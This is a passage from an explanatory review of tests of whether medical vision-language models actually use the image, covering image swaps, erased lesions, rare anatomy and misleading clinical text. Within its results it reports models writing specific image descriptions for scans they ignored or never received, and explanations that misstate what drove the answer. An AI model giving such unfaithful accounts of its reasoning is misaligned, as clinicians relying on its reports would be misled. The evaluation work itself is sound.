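The premium can differ widely between findings, which an overall figure does not show. The four systems that used the image changed 67–92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) when the label reversed. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2–6%. A department should therefore calculate the premium separately for each finding that matters to it. The test needs only the model's answers and a reliable label for each image, so it works on commercial models. With 100 correct answers, though,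 a premium of 32 would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

Swaps can also show how much a model relies on other information in the prompt. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma-27B on 14 questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with one from another examination, usually of the same patient. The model changed 20.94% of its answers when the prompt contained no report, but only 4.26% when it included the original X-ray's report. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made no significant difference in a smaller version of the test.

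Most of these answers did not need to change, because only about a fifth of the swaps altered the label for the finding in question. But in a version of the test with slightly different wording, the model given the report changed its answer no more often when the label changed (4.30%) than when it didn't (4.81%). Following a report is reasonable when it describes the current image, but following an old report in the same way would produce the machine equivalent of satisfaction of report.

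### Covering the evidence

A swap can show whether the answer depends on the image, but not which part of the image matters. To test that, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. As a control, they blacked out a region of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

Covering the marked region changed 29.8% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, and covering the control region changed 9.6%. About 20 of every 100 correct answers therefore depended specifically on the marked region. The figure was about 18 for MedGemma-1.5-4B and 4 for Qwen3-VL-32B.

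The result for RAD-DINO suggests caution in interpreting these numbers. RAD-DINO receives no question, so it can only answer from the image, and it had the highest premium in the audit. Yet covering the marked region changed 6.3% of its correct answers. It must have been using evidence outside the box, such as other signs of the same disease or features that tend to accompany it. Some of the boxes were also poor. Two radiologists checked 120 of them; one judged that 58 accurately covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that 47 did.

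A low score on this test therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the image. A high score can also mislead, because a black rectangle is unusual on an X-ray and may change an answer for that reason alone. Editing the lesion out so that the X-ray still looks natural would avoid this.

Jiang and colleagues compared commercial models' accuracy when only the marked region was visible with their accuracy when that region was hidden. Accuracy was higher with the region visible by 49.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.0 for GPT-5.5, but the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano was 27.1 points less accurate. A larger difference isn't always better, because the correct response when the region was hidden was to say that the image was insufficient. A radiologist who took the same test did this so reliably that the difference was only 4.5 points.

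### How radiologists did on the same X-rays

In Lotfinia and colleagues' audit, two radiologists read 200 of the X-rays, half with the finding in question and half without. They scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

The difference came mainly from false alarms. The radiologists reported a finding on 14% and 26% of the X-rays that didn't have it, compared with 40–49% for the four systems that used the image. The systems' sensitivity was much closer to the radiologists'. The comparison slightly favours the radiologists, who viewed the X-rays at more than twice the width and height in pixels. It also leaves out the leading commercial models, which may do better.

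Three radiologists, including these two, also read a harder set of 80 X-rays, all of which had the finding. They scored 81%, 74% and 59%. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by saying yes every time, and the text-only version of MedGemma scored 84%. A developer who published only this comparison could claim that a model had outperformed radiologists, even though the model had not used the X-rays.

The radiologists also read the X-rays with the marked region covered. This changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of the other's, compared with 21–28% of the answers from the three multimodal models that used the image, on the same X-rays. The researchers had told the radiologists to give their best judgment from the rest of the image, so the radiologist who changed few answers may simply have been good at finding other clues. The radiologists did not read the swapped X-rays, so there is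 no human premium to compare with the models'.

### Why confidence and explanations don't reveal image use

Lotfinia and colleagues found that models were less confident when they had used the image. Qwen3-VL-32B gave its correct answers an average probability of 82% when they depended on the marked region and 94% when they didn't. The other systems that used the image showed the same pattern, though for Gemma-4-26B the difference was under two points. This isn't surprising, because an answer the model is less sure of is easier to change, but it means a department can't find answers that don't depend on the image by looking for low confidence.

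In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took images about which MedGemma had been confident and correct, and degraded them step by step until they were black. They identified the point at which confident, correct answers were no more common than correct answers would be if the model always gave the same answer. At that point, MedGemma still chose an answer over "I don't know" in 16–100% of cases, depending on the type of image and the method of degradation. The spread of its probabilities did not reliably indicate the loss of evidence. Some of these answers may have been justified, because the cut-off is for the group as a whole and some individual images may still have been readable.

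A separate check can identify blank or irrelevant images better than the model's own confidence can. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) combines several signals to judge whether an image is blank or unrelated to the question. Withholding the 30% of answers the detector was least confident about removed more than half of the remaining risk of answers based on such images. But an X-ray of the right patient and body part would pass this check even if the model then ignored it.

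Written explanations are no more reliable. Asadi and colleagues' small text-only model wrote explanations describing X-rays it had never received, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations.

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how often this happens in models that do receive the image. They gave three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, 400 medical questions with the correct image and again with a shuffled one. The models made specific claims about what the image showed in 68–74% of responses. In 38–43% of all responses, or more than half of those with a visual claim, they made such a claim but gave the same answer with the shuffled image. An unchanged answer does not always mean the model ignored the image, because the answer to a yes-or-no question will often be the same for two different images.

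*When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, the Cohere Labs Community team's own summary, gives a clearer example. The researchers replaced an abdominal CT with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal. One version of the model produced an answer that called a chest X-ray unsuitable for assessing the liver, then described the liver as normal anyway.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) altered the text and images of chest X-ray questions and examined how six models' explanations changed. Cues in the text shifted the explanations more than cues in the image did. Commercial models scored 25.0% on attribution, which is roughly whether an explanation identifies what influenced the answer. Open models scored 1.4%, even though some were just as accurate as the commercial ones. A model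 that mentioned a planted cue had not necessarily based its answer on the image.

### What training does to image dependence

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If the wording of a question is enough to find the answer, training also strengthens the model's reliance on the wording.

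Two of the three versions in *Beyond Accuracy* had been trained this way, one on medical questions with images and the other on text alone. Training with images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed with a shuffled image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. Training on text alone changed neither figure much.

With only 400 questions, the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Zafar, Murali and colleagues later reported in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) that it was not statistically significant. They also reported that, without any image, the original model's accuracy was 34.5% and that of the version trained with images was 54.8%. After training, removing the image lowered the model's accuracy by only four percentage points.

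It is unclear what the shuffled images were. The first paper describes them as other images from the same benchmark, and the second as the original image cut into squares and rearranged, yet the two papers give identical results for the three models that appear in both. If the shuffled images were rearranged originals, they kept some of the original texture, so an unchanged answer would be weaker evidence that the model ignored the image.

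The later paper also introduces CORAL, a version of the same model trained to depend more on the image. For each training question, the researchers found a similar-looking image with a different correct answer. The model earned one point for answering correctly and an extra half point if its answer changed when the lookalike replaced the original. A model that relied only on the text would never earn the extra half point. But any change earned it, even if the new answer was wrong for the lookalike, so the training could also reward the kind of instability that the swap premium detects.

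CORAL's results are mixed:

| | Original model | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Wrong with the real image, right with the shuffled one | 14% | 6% |
| Same answer with the real and shuffled images | 52% | 70% |

The first two rows show statistically significant improvements. The third shows a decline on the most direct measure of image dependence, as Zafar and colleagues acknowledge. This decline also explains much of the improvement in the second row, because an answer can only go from wrong to right if it changes. CORAL changed 30% of its answers, while the original model changed 48%. If the same proportion of changes had gone from wrong to right in both models, the 14% would have fallen to about 9% without any improvement in how the model used the image.

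The gain in accuracy may not extend to new questions either, because three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training material. On the fourth, VQA-RAD, accuracy rose by 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −6 to +18 points.

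## Testing models on images that contradict expectation

Removing an image, or swapping in another patient's, can show whether a model's answer depends on the image. It shows less about how the model responds when the image plainly contradicts the usual answer, because the replacement scan is often ordinary too. Testing that response requires images on which a person can see that the expected answer is wrong. Researchers have found such images in patients with rare anatomy and made others by editing a finding out of a scan. Both kinds are used in counterfactual image tests, which keep the question fixed while the image changes.

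The two kinds of image test opposite expectations. For rare anatomy, the expected answer is the normal one, such as "five fingers" for a hand that has six. When a finding has been erased, the question itself suggests that the finding is there. People usually have a reason to ask "Is there a polyp?", so a model may have learned that the answer tends to be yes.

### Rare anatomy in real patients

Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) introduced a test set called AdversarialAnatomyBench in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*. It contains 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matching images of the usual anatomy, across 20 body regions and seven kinds of imaging. Each of its 34 questions applies to both kinds of image. Most ask for a count, and the rest ask for a simple fact, such as which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. A model that ignored the images and always gave the usual answer would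 score 100% on the usual images and 0% on the unusual ones.

The questions require little medical knowledge, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from ignorance of a disease. Three medical students with little radiology experience answered 83% of the questions about the unusual images correctly, so the deciding evidence was usually visible even to a beginner.

The 25 models did much worse:

| Reader | Usual anatomy | Unusual anatomy | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
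|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students (average) | 91% | 83% | 8 | 9% |
| 25 models (average) | 71% | 28% | 43 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 36 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 41% | 26 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 41 | 51% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 26% | 55 | 68% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Mayer and colleagues' summary gives relative drops of 39–51% for the three best models. Llama 4 Maverick lost 26 percentage points, which is 39% of the 67% it started with. Its drop is the smallest in the table partly because its accuracy on ordinary anatomy was the lowest.

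Mayer and colleagues tested whether the errors followed expectation by calculating a bias rate, the share of answers on unusual images that matched the usual anatomy. GPT-5 was wrong on 56% of the unusual images and had a bias rate of 49%, so nearly nine in ten of its errors matched the usual anatomy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an error rate of 74% and a bias rate of 69%.

A high bias rate is more informative for counting questions, where a model could be wrong in many ways, than for the question about the tip of the heart. That question has only two possible answers, so any wrong answer on an unusual image matches the usual anatomy. The best-known counting example is the horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys have fused into one. Models answered that there were two kidneys in 96% of these cases. Some doctors might also call a horseshoe kidney two joined kidneys, though, so an extra finger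 is a clearer example.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of unusual anatomy. GPT-5 scored 0% on 16 of the 34 kinds. GPT-5's drop grows from 36 to 46 points if each kind counts equally, regardless of how many images it has. But many kinds have only a few images (the tip of the heart has four), so a score of 0% may rest on very few answers.

Mayer and colleagues found that image quality was similar in the two groups. Poorer images could have explained the gap, since pictures of rare conditions may come from older or worse scans. The gap also remained when they blurred and dimmed all the images and added noise to them.

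### Whether size, reasoning or warnings help

Mayer and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and found that larger models did not close the gap.

More reasoning made no clear difference either. GPT-5 scored 43%, 44% and 43% on unusual images at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43%, 40% and 44%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 29%, 26% and 27%. Extra reasoning helps a great deal in mathematics and programming, where a model can, for example, check a proof step by step, but it can't recover a visual detail that the model failed to detect, such as a sixth finger.

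The researchers also warned eight models that an image might show a rare case, or told them to ignore what is common in the population. Neither prompt closed the gap. They tried nine other prompts on three models, including one that told the model to reason in German in case its expectations were tied to English, and none of these closed the gap. Showing a model two solved examples, one usual and one unusual, didn't close it either. When models could answer "unsure", they did so on at most 10% of the unusual images, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

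In one experiment, Mayer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around every finger, kidney or other structure instead of counting them, and then counted the boxes. The number was right for 84% of the usual images and 10% of the unusual ones. In 74% of the unusual images, the model drew the usual number of boxes. The error therefore also occurs when the model doesn't answer in words.

A specific hint did change the answers. The researchers told three models that the image probably showed unusual anatomy, suggested an unusual answer, and said to answer differently only if the image provided direct evidence. The hinted answer was correct for unusual images and wrong for usual ones.

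| Model | Unusual images, no hint | Unusual images, correct hint | Usual images, no hint | Usual images, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 82% | 81% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 50% | 67% | 57% |

The prompt contained the answer, so GPT-5's 95% doesn't mean it had learned to detect the anomalies. It gave the hinted answer on 95% of the images where the hint was right and on at most 58% of those where the hint was wrong, a difference of at least 37 points. Without a hint, it gave the usual answer on 80% of the usual images and 49% of the unusual ones, a difference of 31 points. So GPT-5 was using the image to some extent both with and without the hint. The hint changed which answer it tended to give much more than it changed how well it could tell the images apart.

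The hint may have corrected some answers that weren't expectation-driven misreadings, because a model that couldn't detect the anomaly would also have followed the hint. The general warning is a fairer test because it doesn't supply the answer, but it hardly helped. In the missing-clavicle study, by contrast, radiologists noticed the missing bone far more often when told only that the X-ray was meant to look for cancer.

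The expected answer can also change with the question. For 70 of the images, Mayer and colleagues wrote questions about what a doctor should do. One asked whether a single resuscitation team was enough for a delivery, with an ultrasound showing either one fetus or more. On these questions, GPT-5 scored 89% on unusual images and 23% on usual ones. The models seem to have chosen the more cautious option more often, which was correct for the unusual anatomy. Always choosing it would have given a score of 50% overall, and GPT-5 scored 56%. On a test with only the unusual images, GPT-5 would have scored 89% and looked safe.

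A very general question, whether the models could see anything atypical, also gave poor results, because most of the ten models tested answered yes for most images, both usual and unusual. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, named the actual anomaly in only 34% of the unusual images it had flagged. Some of the "usual" images may have contained other abnormalities, so some of the yes answers for those images may have been correct.

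The leading models in this test date from 2025, and there appear to be no published results for their successors. Radiology scores have risen quickly since then, so the 28% average probably understates what current models can do, by an unknown amount. The test images are public, so later models may have trained on them. Tests with erased findings provide more recent evidence.

### Erasing a finding

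*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 31 October 2026. The main test used 219 images, each with a lesion that experts had outlined: colonoscopy photographs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, brain MRI, and a mixed set of CT and MRI. Software erased each lesion and a thin margin around it, then filled the hole with plausible tissue.

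Gurram also made a control version of each image, because a model might respond to traces of the editing instead of the missing lesion. For the control, Gurram moved the same outline to another part of the image and filled it with the same software, so the edit is equally large but the lesion is intact. The correct answer is "absent" for the erased image and "present" for the control.

The main measure is the evidence gap (Gurram's term is "Evidence Sensitivity Gap"):

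evidence gap = share of erased images answered "absent" − share of control images answered "absent"

Referring the case to a doctor counts as "absent" here. Like the swap specificity premium, the gap is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, and it averages 0 for a model that reacts only to the fact that an image was edited.

Suppose a developer adjusts a model twice and gets these invented results:

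| Version | "Absent" on erased images | "Absent" on control images | Evidence gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 15% | 45 points | 1.3 |
| More willing to answer "absent" | 75% | 30% | 45 points | 1.2 |
| Less willing to answer "absent" | 20% | 2% | 18 points | 1.2 |

The version that answers "absent" more readily reports 25% of the erased lesions instead of 40%, but it also misses twice as many real ones. The gap between the rates at which it reports real and erased lesions is unchanged, so only its threshold has moved. If the developer published only the results for erased images, this version would look like a clear improvement.

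The version that seldom answers "absent" discriminates about as well as the others, but its gap is much smaller because its threshold is extreme. Gaps are therefore easiest to compare between models that answer "absent" for a similar share of intact lesions. For some comparisons, Gurram also reports the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Small changes to a test can also change a model's answers. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma 4B about pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 75% when they listed the option "no pneumonia" first. Their figures imply that this change raised the number of pneumonias it found from about 6 to about 25 of the 50, with almost no false alarms in either case. Two models' results are therefore comparable only if the wording and the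 order of the options are identical.

### How the models did on erased findings

The nine leading models reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions as present. They were right on 83–89% of the images that still contained the lesion. The table shows six of these models, an older open model, and MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram trained on edited images. The column for control images is calculated from the other figures, on the assumption that every answer was "present", "absent" or a referral.

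| Model | Erased lesions reported as present | Intact lesions denied on control images | Evidence gap (points) | Findings reported on healthy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 9.6% | 15% | 75.8 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.1% | 12% | 47.0 | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48.4% | 11% | 40.2 | 16.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.1% | 14% | 34.2 | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.9% | 13% | 32.9 | 23.6% |
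| GPT-6 Astra | 58.9% | 11% | 30.6 | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 11% | 26.9 | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.5% | 80% | 14.6 | 24.7% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the fewest erased lesions, but only because it denied nearly all lesions, intact or erased. MedScope-4B denied about as many intact lesions as the leading models did, so a different threshold for reporting lesions can't explain its advantage, a much larger gap between its reporting rates for intact and erased lesions.

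Three of the leading models still reported 37–66% of the erased lesions when Gurram retested them on 150 cases under different conditions. These were a cautious prompt, solved examples, more reasoning, higher image resolution, and a plain prompt without the zoom and contrast tools the models normally had. Solved examples helped GPT-6 Astra most, lowering the share of erased lesions it reported from 53% to 38%.

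Gurram concludes that these models often answer from the question instead of the image, but the results for healthy images, in the last column of the table, do not fully fit that conclusion. The leading models reported findings on only 9–31% of these images, which came with the same kinds of question. If the wording alone had produced the answers, the rate should have been about the same as for the erased images. The two sets contain different mixtures of scans, which may explain part of the difference, but something in the erased images may also still have indicated disease.

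### What doctors saw in the erased images

Two trainee physicians, one in internal medicine and one in radiology, examined 128 of the images without knowing which ones software had edited. They judged whether the finding was present:

| Image | Readings that reported the finding |
|---|---|
| Original, with the lesion | 86% |
| Control, edited elsewhere | 91% |
| Lesion erased | 54.7% |
| Healthy, unedited | 36% |

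The physicians still reported a finding in more than half of their readings of erased images. This rate is within the range of the nine leading models, although the models' rates come from the full set of images. So for many of the images, answering "present" may not have been a failure to look.

Gurram didn't ask the physicians what they had seen. A tumour can push aside or swell the tissue around it, and erasing the tumour doesn't undo that. The outline may also have missed part of the lesion. For four of the 13 erased images that most of the physicians read as "present", the question was whether there was any abnormality, so another finding could have made "yes" correct. The physicians were also inexperienced and reported findings on a third of the healthy images, so some of their readings of erased images were probably false alarms.

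The evidence is strongest for colonoscopy, where a polyp is usually a distinct lump that leaves little trace when erased from an image. The physicians reported a polyp in 3 of 12 readings of erased images and 2 of 12 readings of healthy ones. Across all 83 colonoscopy cases, the leading models reported 45% of the erased polyps and 96% of the real ones, while MedScope-4B reported 1% of the erased ones. The leading models' reports of erased polyps are good candidates for expectation-driven misreading, although physicians checked only six of the erased colonoscopy images.

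Ten erased images of various kinds passed the strictest check, in which both physicians agreed that the finding was gone. The leading models reported the finding in 26% of their answers on these images (95% confidence interval 10–42%), compared with 82% on the 13 images where the physicians still saw something. The headline range of 41–62% therefore probably overstates how often the models reported something with no visible basis.

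### Traces that the editing leaves

The physicians could hardly tell edited images from unedited ones (area under the curve 0.54–0.55), but a small image classifier trained for the purpose distinguished control images from originals with an area under the curve of 0.83. A model may therefore detect edits that doctors do not notice.

The choice of editing tool can also change a model's score. On the same 125 cases and outlines, Gemini 4 Argon still reported 33% of the lesions erased by the main tool, 40% of those erased by an image generator, and 9% of those erased by an older method that leaves smooth patches. Gurram attributes the 9% to the model recognising the patches as edits. The image generator may instead raise the rate by filling the hole with tissue that looks like a new lesion, and the physicians did not see its images.

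A model trained on edited images can learn to rely on the traces that editing leaves. Gurram trained one version of a model on images with lesions erased, without control images. When a tool not used in training edited another part of the image, this version reported 43% of the lesions that were still there as absent. It had apparently learned that an edited image contains no lesion. Adding control images to the training data reduced this rate to 16–23%.

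A model could still learn that an edit close to the suspected lesion means "absent". To check, Gurram edited a ring of tissue just outside the lesion. With the tool used in training, an early version of the model reported 8% of intact lesions as absent after a ring edit and 4% after an edit farther away, a difference that could be due to chance. With the unfamiliar tool, the rates were 20% and 13%. Most of those extra errors were on chest X-rays, and a comparison with the untrained model suggested that training had made the model more sensitive to unfamiliar edits, wherever they were.

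### Training on edited pairs

MedScope-4B started as Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model with an evidence gap of 34 points. Gurram trained it on original, erased, control and healthy images, and the gap rose to 76 points. Training on similar material without the edited images gave an average gap of 28 points. Adding enough healthy images to match the share of "absent" answers gave a gap of 21.5 points, so the improvement didn't come simply from seeing more negative examples.

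A similar method works on three-dimensional scans. *ORGANIC3D* (2026) tests CT models by erasing a whole organ and measuring how far their performance on findings falls. Training that rewards a response to the erasure roughly doubled this drop, from 13.5 to 28.5 points on one dataset and from 9.4 to 21.3 on another, while accuracy on ordinary scans stayed similar. The model also responded when the researchers filled in the organ in ways not used in training. However, erasing an organ changes a scan much more than erasing a lesion would.

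Gurram then tried twelve more training methods and system designs, including reinforcement learning, adjusting the image encoder, and having several models check each other. None reliably improved discrimination. One method rewarded the model for giving consistent answers to the original and control images. On edits by unfamiliar tools, the model's accuracy on images containing a lesion rose by 3 percentage points. But it also reported findings more often, by 5 points on healthy images and by 7 points on erased images from outside hospitals. A lower threshold for answering "present" would produce all three changes.

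Gurram also screened 270 rules for turning models' outputs into final decisions, for example by referring uncertain cases to a doctor. Nineteen of the first 128 met the criteria on one half of the validation cases, but none met them on the other half. The remaining 142 all failed on the first half. This is expected in theory, because a rule can't separate two images if it receives the same outputs for both. A rule can still refer more cases, which may be worth doing.

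Many of these methods were trained only once, so the negative results are not conclusive. One reinforcement-learning run raised the evidence gap on outside images by 8 points but also produced more false alarms on healthy images. Rewarding the model for changing its answer when its scan was swapped for another patient's made no clear difference, perhaps because whole scans are too easy to tell apart.

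### The missed pneumothoraces

In a new set of chest X-rays, MedScope-4B missed the pneumothorax in all 48 X-rays that had one, answering "no" with a probability close to 100%. Gemini 4 Argon detected it in 69% of the 42 that were also available at their original resolution.

The training data probably explain this. Only 54 of about 7,000 chest X-ray examples in the first stage of training included a question about pneumothorax. The correct answer was "no" for 80% of them, and the rest came from four images with the disease. At original resolution, the models from the first and second stages still found 40% of the pneumothoraces, but the model from the third stage found none. Gurram didn't notice because the images used to choose the final model included no pneumothorax.

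A model trained to report only what the image shows had thus acquired a strong expectation about one disease. The X-rays did affect its answers somewhat. When asked whether there was any abnormality, it answered yes for 83% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and 58% of those without one.

Gurram retrained the model with images from 150 pneumothorax patients and 150 others. Adding these images only to the last stage of training allowed the model to find 27 of 100 pneumothoraces in new patients. Adding them to every stage raised this to 53, a large improvement, though the model still missed almost half. It also gave 5 false alarms among 100 healthy patients. Performance on the main test hardly changed.

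MedScope-4B also did poorly on the rest of the new images. Across the whole outside set, which also included brain MRI, breast ultrasound and colonoscopy, it was right on 48% of the images with a lesion, compared with 74% for Gemini 4 Argon. It falsely reported only 8% of the erased lesions, compared with 31.5% for Gemini, but it also denied about half of the intact ones. A department that compared only the rates of false reports would therefore have chosen MedScope-4B, even though it missed far more disease. Its evidence gap was 39 points, compared with 43.5 for Gemini, so much of its lead on the main test may depend on training with images from the same sources.

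### Altered tumours and missing parts

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) changed how a lesion looked instead of erasing it. Their test set, PriVE-Bench, mostly contains images of everyday objects, but 250 are brain MRI slices. MRI can record the same slice in several ways, called sequences, and a tissue's brightness varies between them. The researchers replaced the tumour in one sequence with the same tumour from another and asked models whether it matched the rest of the slice.

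Eight models averaged 35% correct on the altered slices, and 59% of their answers followed the expectation that a scan is consistent. The prompt included a reminder of that expectation, so this is a stress test and not an estimate of everyday performance. The models also did poorly on unaltered slices, averaging 53%. Gemma-3-12B scored 31% on unaltered slices and 67% on altered ones, which suggests that it tended to call any slice inconsistent.

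Adding an enlarged view of the tumour reduced expected answers by 10.5 points but raised correct answers by only 5.3. Vague or unclassifiable answers made up the rest of the change. Sun and colleagues count these separately because a lower bias rate can come from more vague answers instead of better reading. The task has no direct clinical meaning, because no scanner produces the kind of image it uses.

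*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) comes closer to the missing clavicle example, although its images are of ordinary objects. It tests ten models on images of familiar objects with an essential part removed, and the models often report the part as present. In one case, a model used a tool to enlarge the tail of an aircraft. The enlarged image clearly showed that the horizontal stabiliser was missing, but the model's answer was that the tool had cropped it out.

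### Choosing between real and edited images

Images of real rare anatomy are a safer basis than altered images for claims about how a model handles actual patients, because no software has changed them and a radiologist can usually confirm the correct answer. But each unusual image and its match come from different people, so they differ in more than the anatomy. Such images are also scarce, so scores are less precise. With 100 images, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and with the four images of the heart, a single answer changes the score by 25 points.

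Editing can produce hundreds of image pairs that are nearly identical except for the lesion, so it is better for comparing models or tracking the effect of retraining, if the edits work. They work poorly for diffuse disease. On X-rays with the widespread shadows of COVID-19, even MedScope-4B's evidence gap was only 5 points, probably because erasing the outlined area left much of the disease visible.

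The choice of test also depends on the model's intended use. Erasing lesions mainly measures false reports prompted by a question, which matters for a model that answers doctors' questions. A model that drafts reports is more likely to cause harm by writing "normal" when something is wrong. Images of rare anatomy test this expectation of normality more directly. Inserting lesions into healthy scans could test this on a larger scale, but Gurram used inserted lesions only for training.

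Both tests rely on short questions, while a draft can contain dozens of statements. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a check for longer text. Software finds the part of the image that each phrase seems to describe, disrupts that part, and runs the model again with the same instruction. This needs no reference report, so a department could use it on any scan. If a phrase stays the same, the model may have invented it, but the software may instead have disrupted the wrong area.

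A department could start by searching its old reports for variants such as horseshoe kidneys and pairing each scan with an ordinary one. This would find only the variants that radiologists had noticed, so the test would probably be somewhat too easy. If the department also edits images to erase findings, it should have radiologists read the edited scans blind, mixed with healthy ones, and discard any on which they still see the finding. It should also include control edits, more than one editing tool and enough examples of every disease that matters. Gurram's main test included blind reading, control edits and multiple editing tools in some form, but only a separate set of X-rays revealed that the model could not find a pneumothorax.

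## Testing models with misleading clinical text

The requests, earlier reports and notes given to a model with an image can be wrong, out of date or about another patient. Researchers measure how much this text affects a model's output by changing the text while keeping the image the same. Other researchers tested radiologists in a similar way, by giving them true and false histories.

### How to build the test

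The tester starts with images whose findings a radiologist has confirmed and asks the model about each one without any context. The tester keeps only the images the model reads correctly, because misleading text can't spoil an answer that was already wrong. For each remaining image, a radiologist chooses a wrong but plausible finding and writes two versions of the same context, one that fits the image and one that suggests the wrong finding. The tester then asks the original question with each version, in a new conversation each time.

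Two measures describe the result:

switch-to-wrong rate = correct answers that become wrong with the context / answers correct from the image alone

share matching the suggestion = switched answers that give the suggested finding / all switched answers

Suppose a model reads 72 of 240 X-rays correctly from the image alone. When a misleading earlier report is added, 45 of those 72 answers become wrong, so the switch-to-wrong rate is 62.5%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Of the 45 wrong answers, 34 (76%) give the finding that the report suggested. If there were 12 possible answers and the switches were spread evenly over the 11 wrong ones, only about four would match the suggestion. The 34 are good candidates for expectation-driven misreading, because the model had answered correctly from the image and then switched to the suggested finding. The other 11 answers moved to findings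 the report had not suggested, which looks more like instability.

A model can change its answer even when the input stays the same. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave a leading model the same 60 exam questions and images twice, at the setting meant to give the most repeatable answers, and three answers differed. A tester should therefore also repeat each question without context to find out how many answers would have changed anyway.

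### Results for five kinds of context

The most thorough test of this kind is MC-CXR, which Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) built from 240 chest X-rays. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose the most likely of 12 answers, one of which was "no finding".

Three of the five kinds of context were text: the request, the report of an earlier X-ray, and a preliminary note on the current one. A radiologist wrote the misleading versions by changing the finding and keeping other details, such as its side and severity. The other two were visual: an earlier X-ray and an arrow on the current one. The misleading earlier X-ray came from a different patient who had the suggested finding. The arrow pointed either to the real finding or away from it.

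The table gives averages for the ten models:

| Context | Switched to wrong, true context | Switched to wrong, misleading context | Share of misleading-context switches matching the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13% | 78% | 85% |
| Earlier report | 28% | 61% | 65% |
| Request | 31% | 46% | 64% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29% | 36% | 18% |
| Arrow | 42% | 62% | 17% |

Across all ten models, 74.6% of the answer changes that followed misleading text matched the suggested finding, compared with 17.6% of those that followed misleading visual context. The arrow changed answers about as often as the earlier report did, but rarely to the suggested finding. This may be because text can name a disease while an arrow only points to a place, rather than because models rely more on text than on images. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the visual cues alone would have suggested the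 intended finding.

The column for true context serves as a control. Models lost 46% of their correct answers with a misleading request and 31% with the patient's real one, so the misleading content accounts for only about 14 points. The difference is 33 points for the earlier report and 65 for the preliminary note. The note's difference is so large partly because the true version gave away the answer. Real requests and old reports do not always point to the current finding, which may explain some of the switches they caused.

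### Low accuracy and forced answers

Given only the image, the models were right on just 8–36% of the X-rays. Llama 3.2 scored about 8%, the rate expected from guessing among 12 answers, so all 20 of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are likely to change whenever the prompt does, which inflates the switch-to-wrong rate. Excluding the models that scored below 20% barely changed the difference between text and visual context, but the remaining models must have made some lucky guesses too.

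The models also had no option to abstain. They had to reply with a single letter, and Lee and colleagues counted any other reply as wrong. A radiologist who disagrees with a preliminary note can say so in the report or phone the colleague who wrote it. Lee and colleagues also ran the commercial models in May 2026 with minimal reasoning, and newer versions have since replaced them.

Evidence on newer models is limited. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, one case with a history written to conflict with the image. All seven chose the correct option, although the graders failed three for misreading the image. Sharma and colleagues conclude that models trust a misleading history over correct imaging, but a single case in which every system chose correctly is weak support for this. They may also sell evaluations based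 on their test, which would give them an interest in the test being hard.

### Swapping the text between patients

A tester can take misleading text from another patient instead of writing it. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) did this in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* with 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half with one of five findings. They asked eight models whether each X-ray was abnormal.

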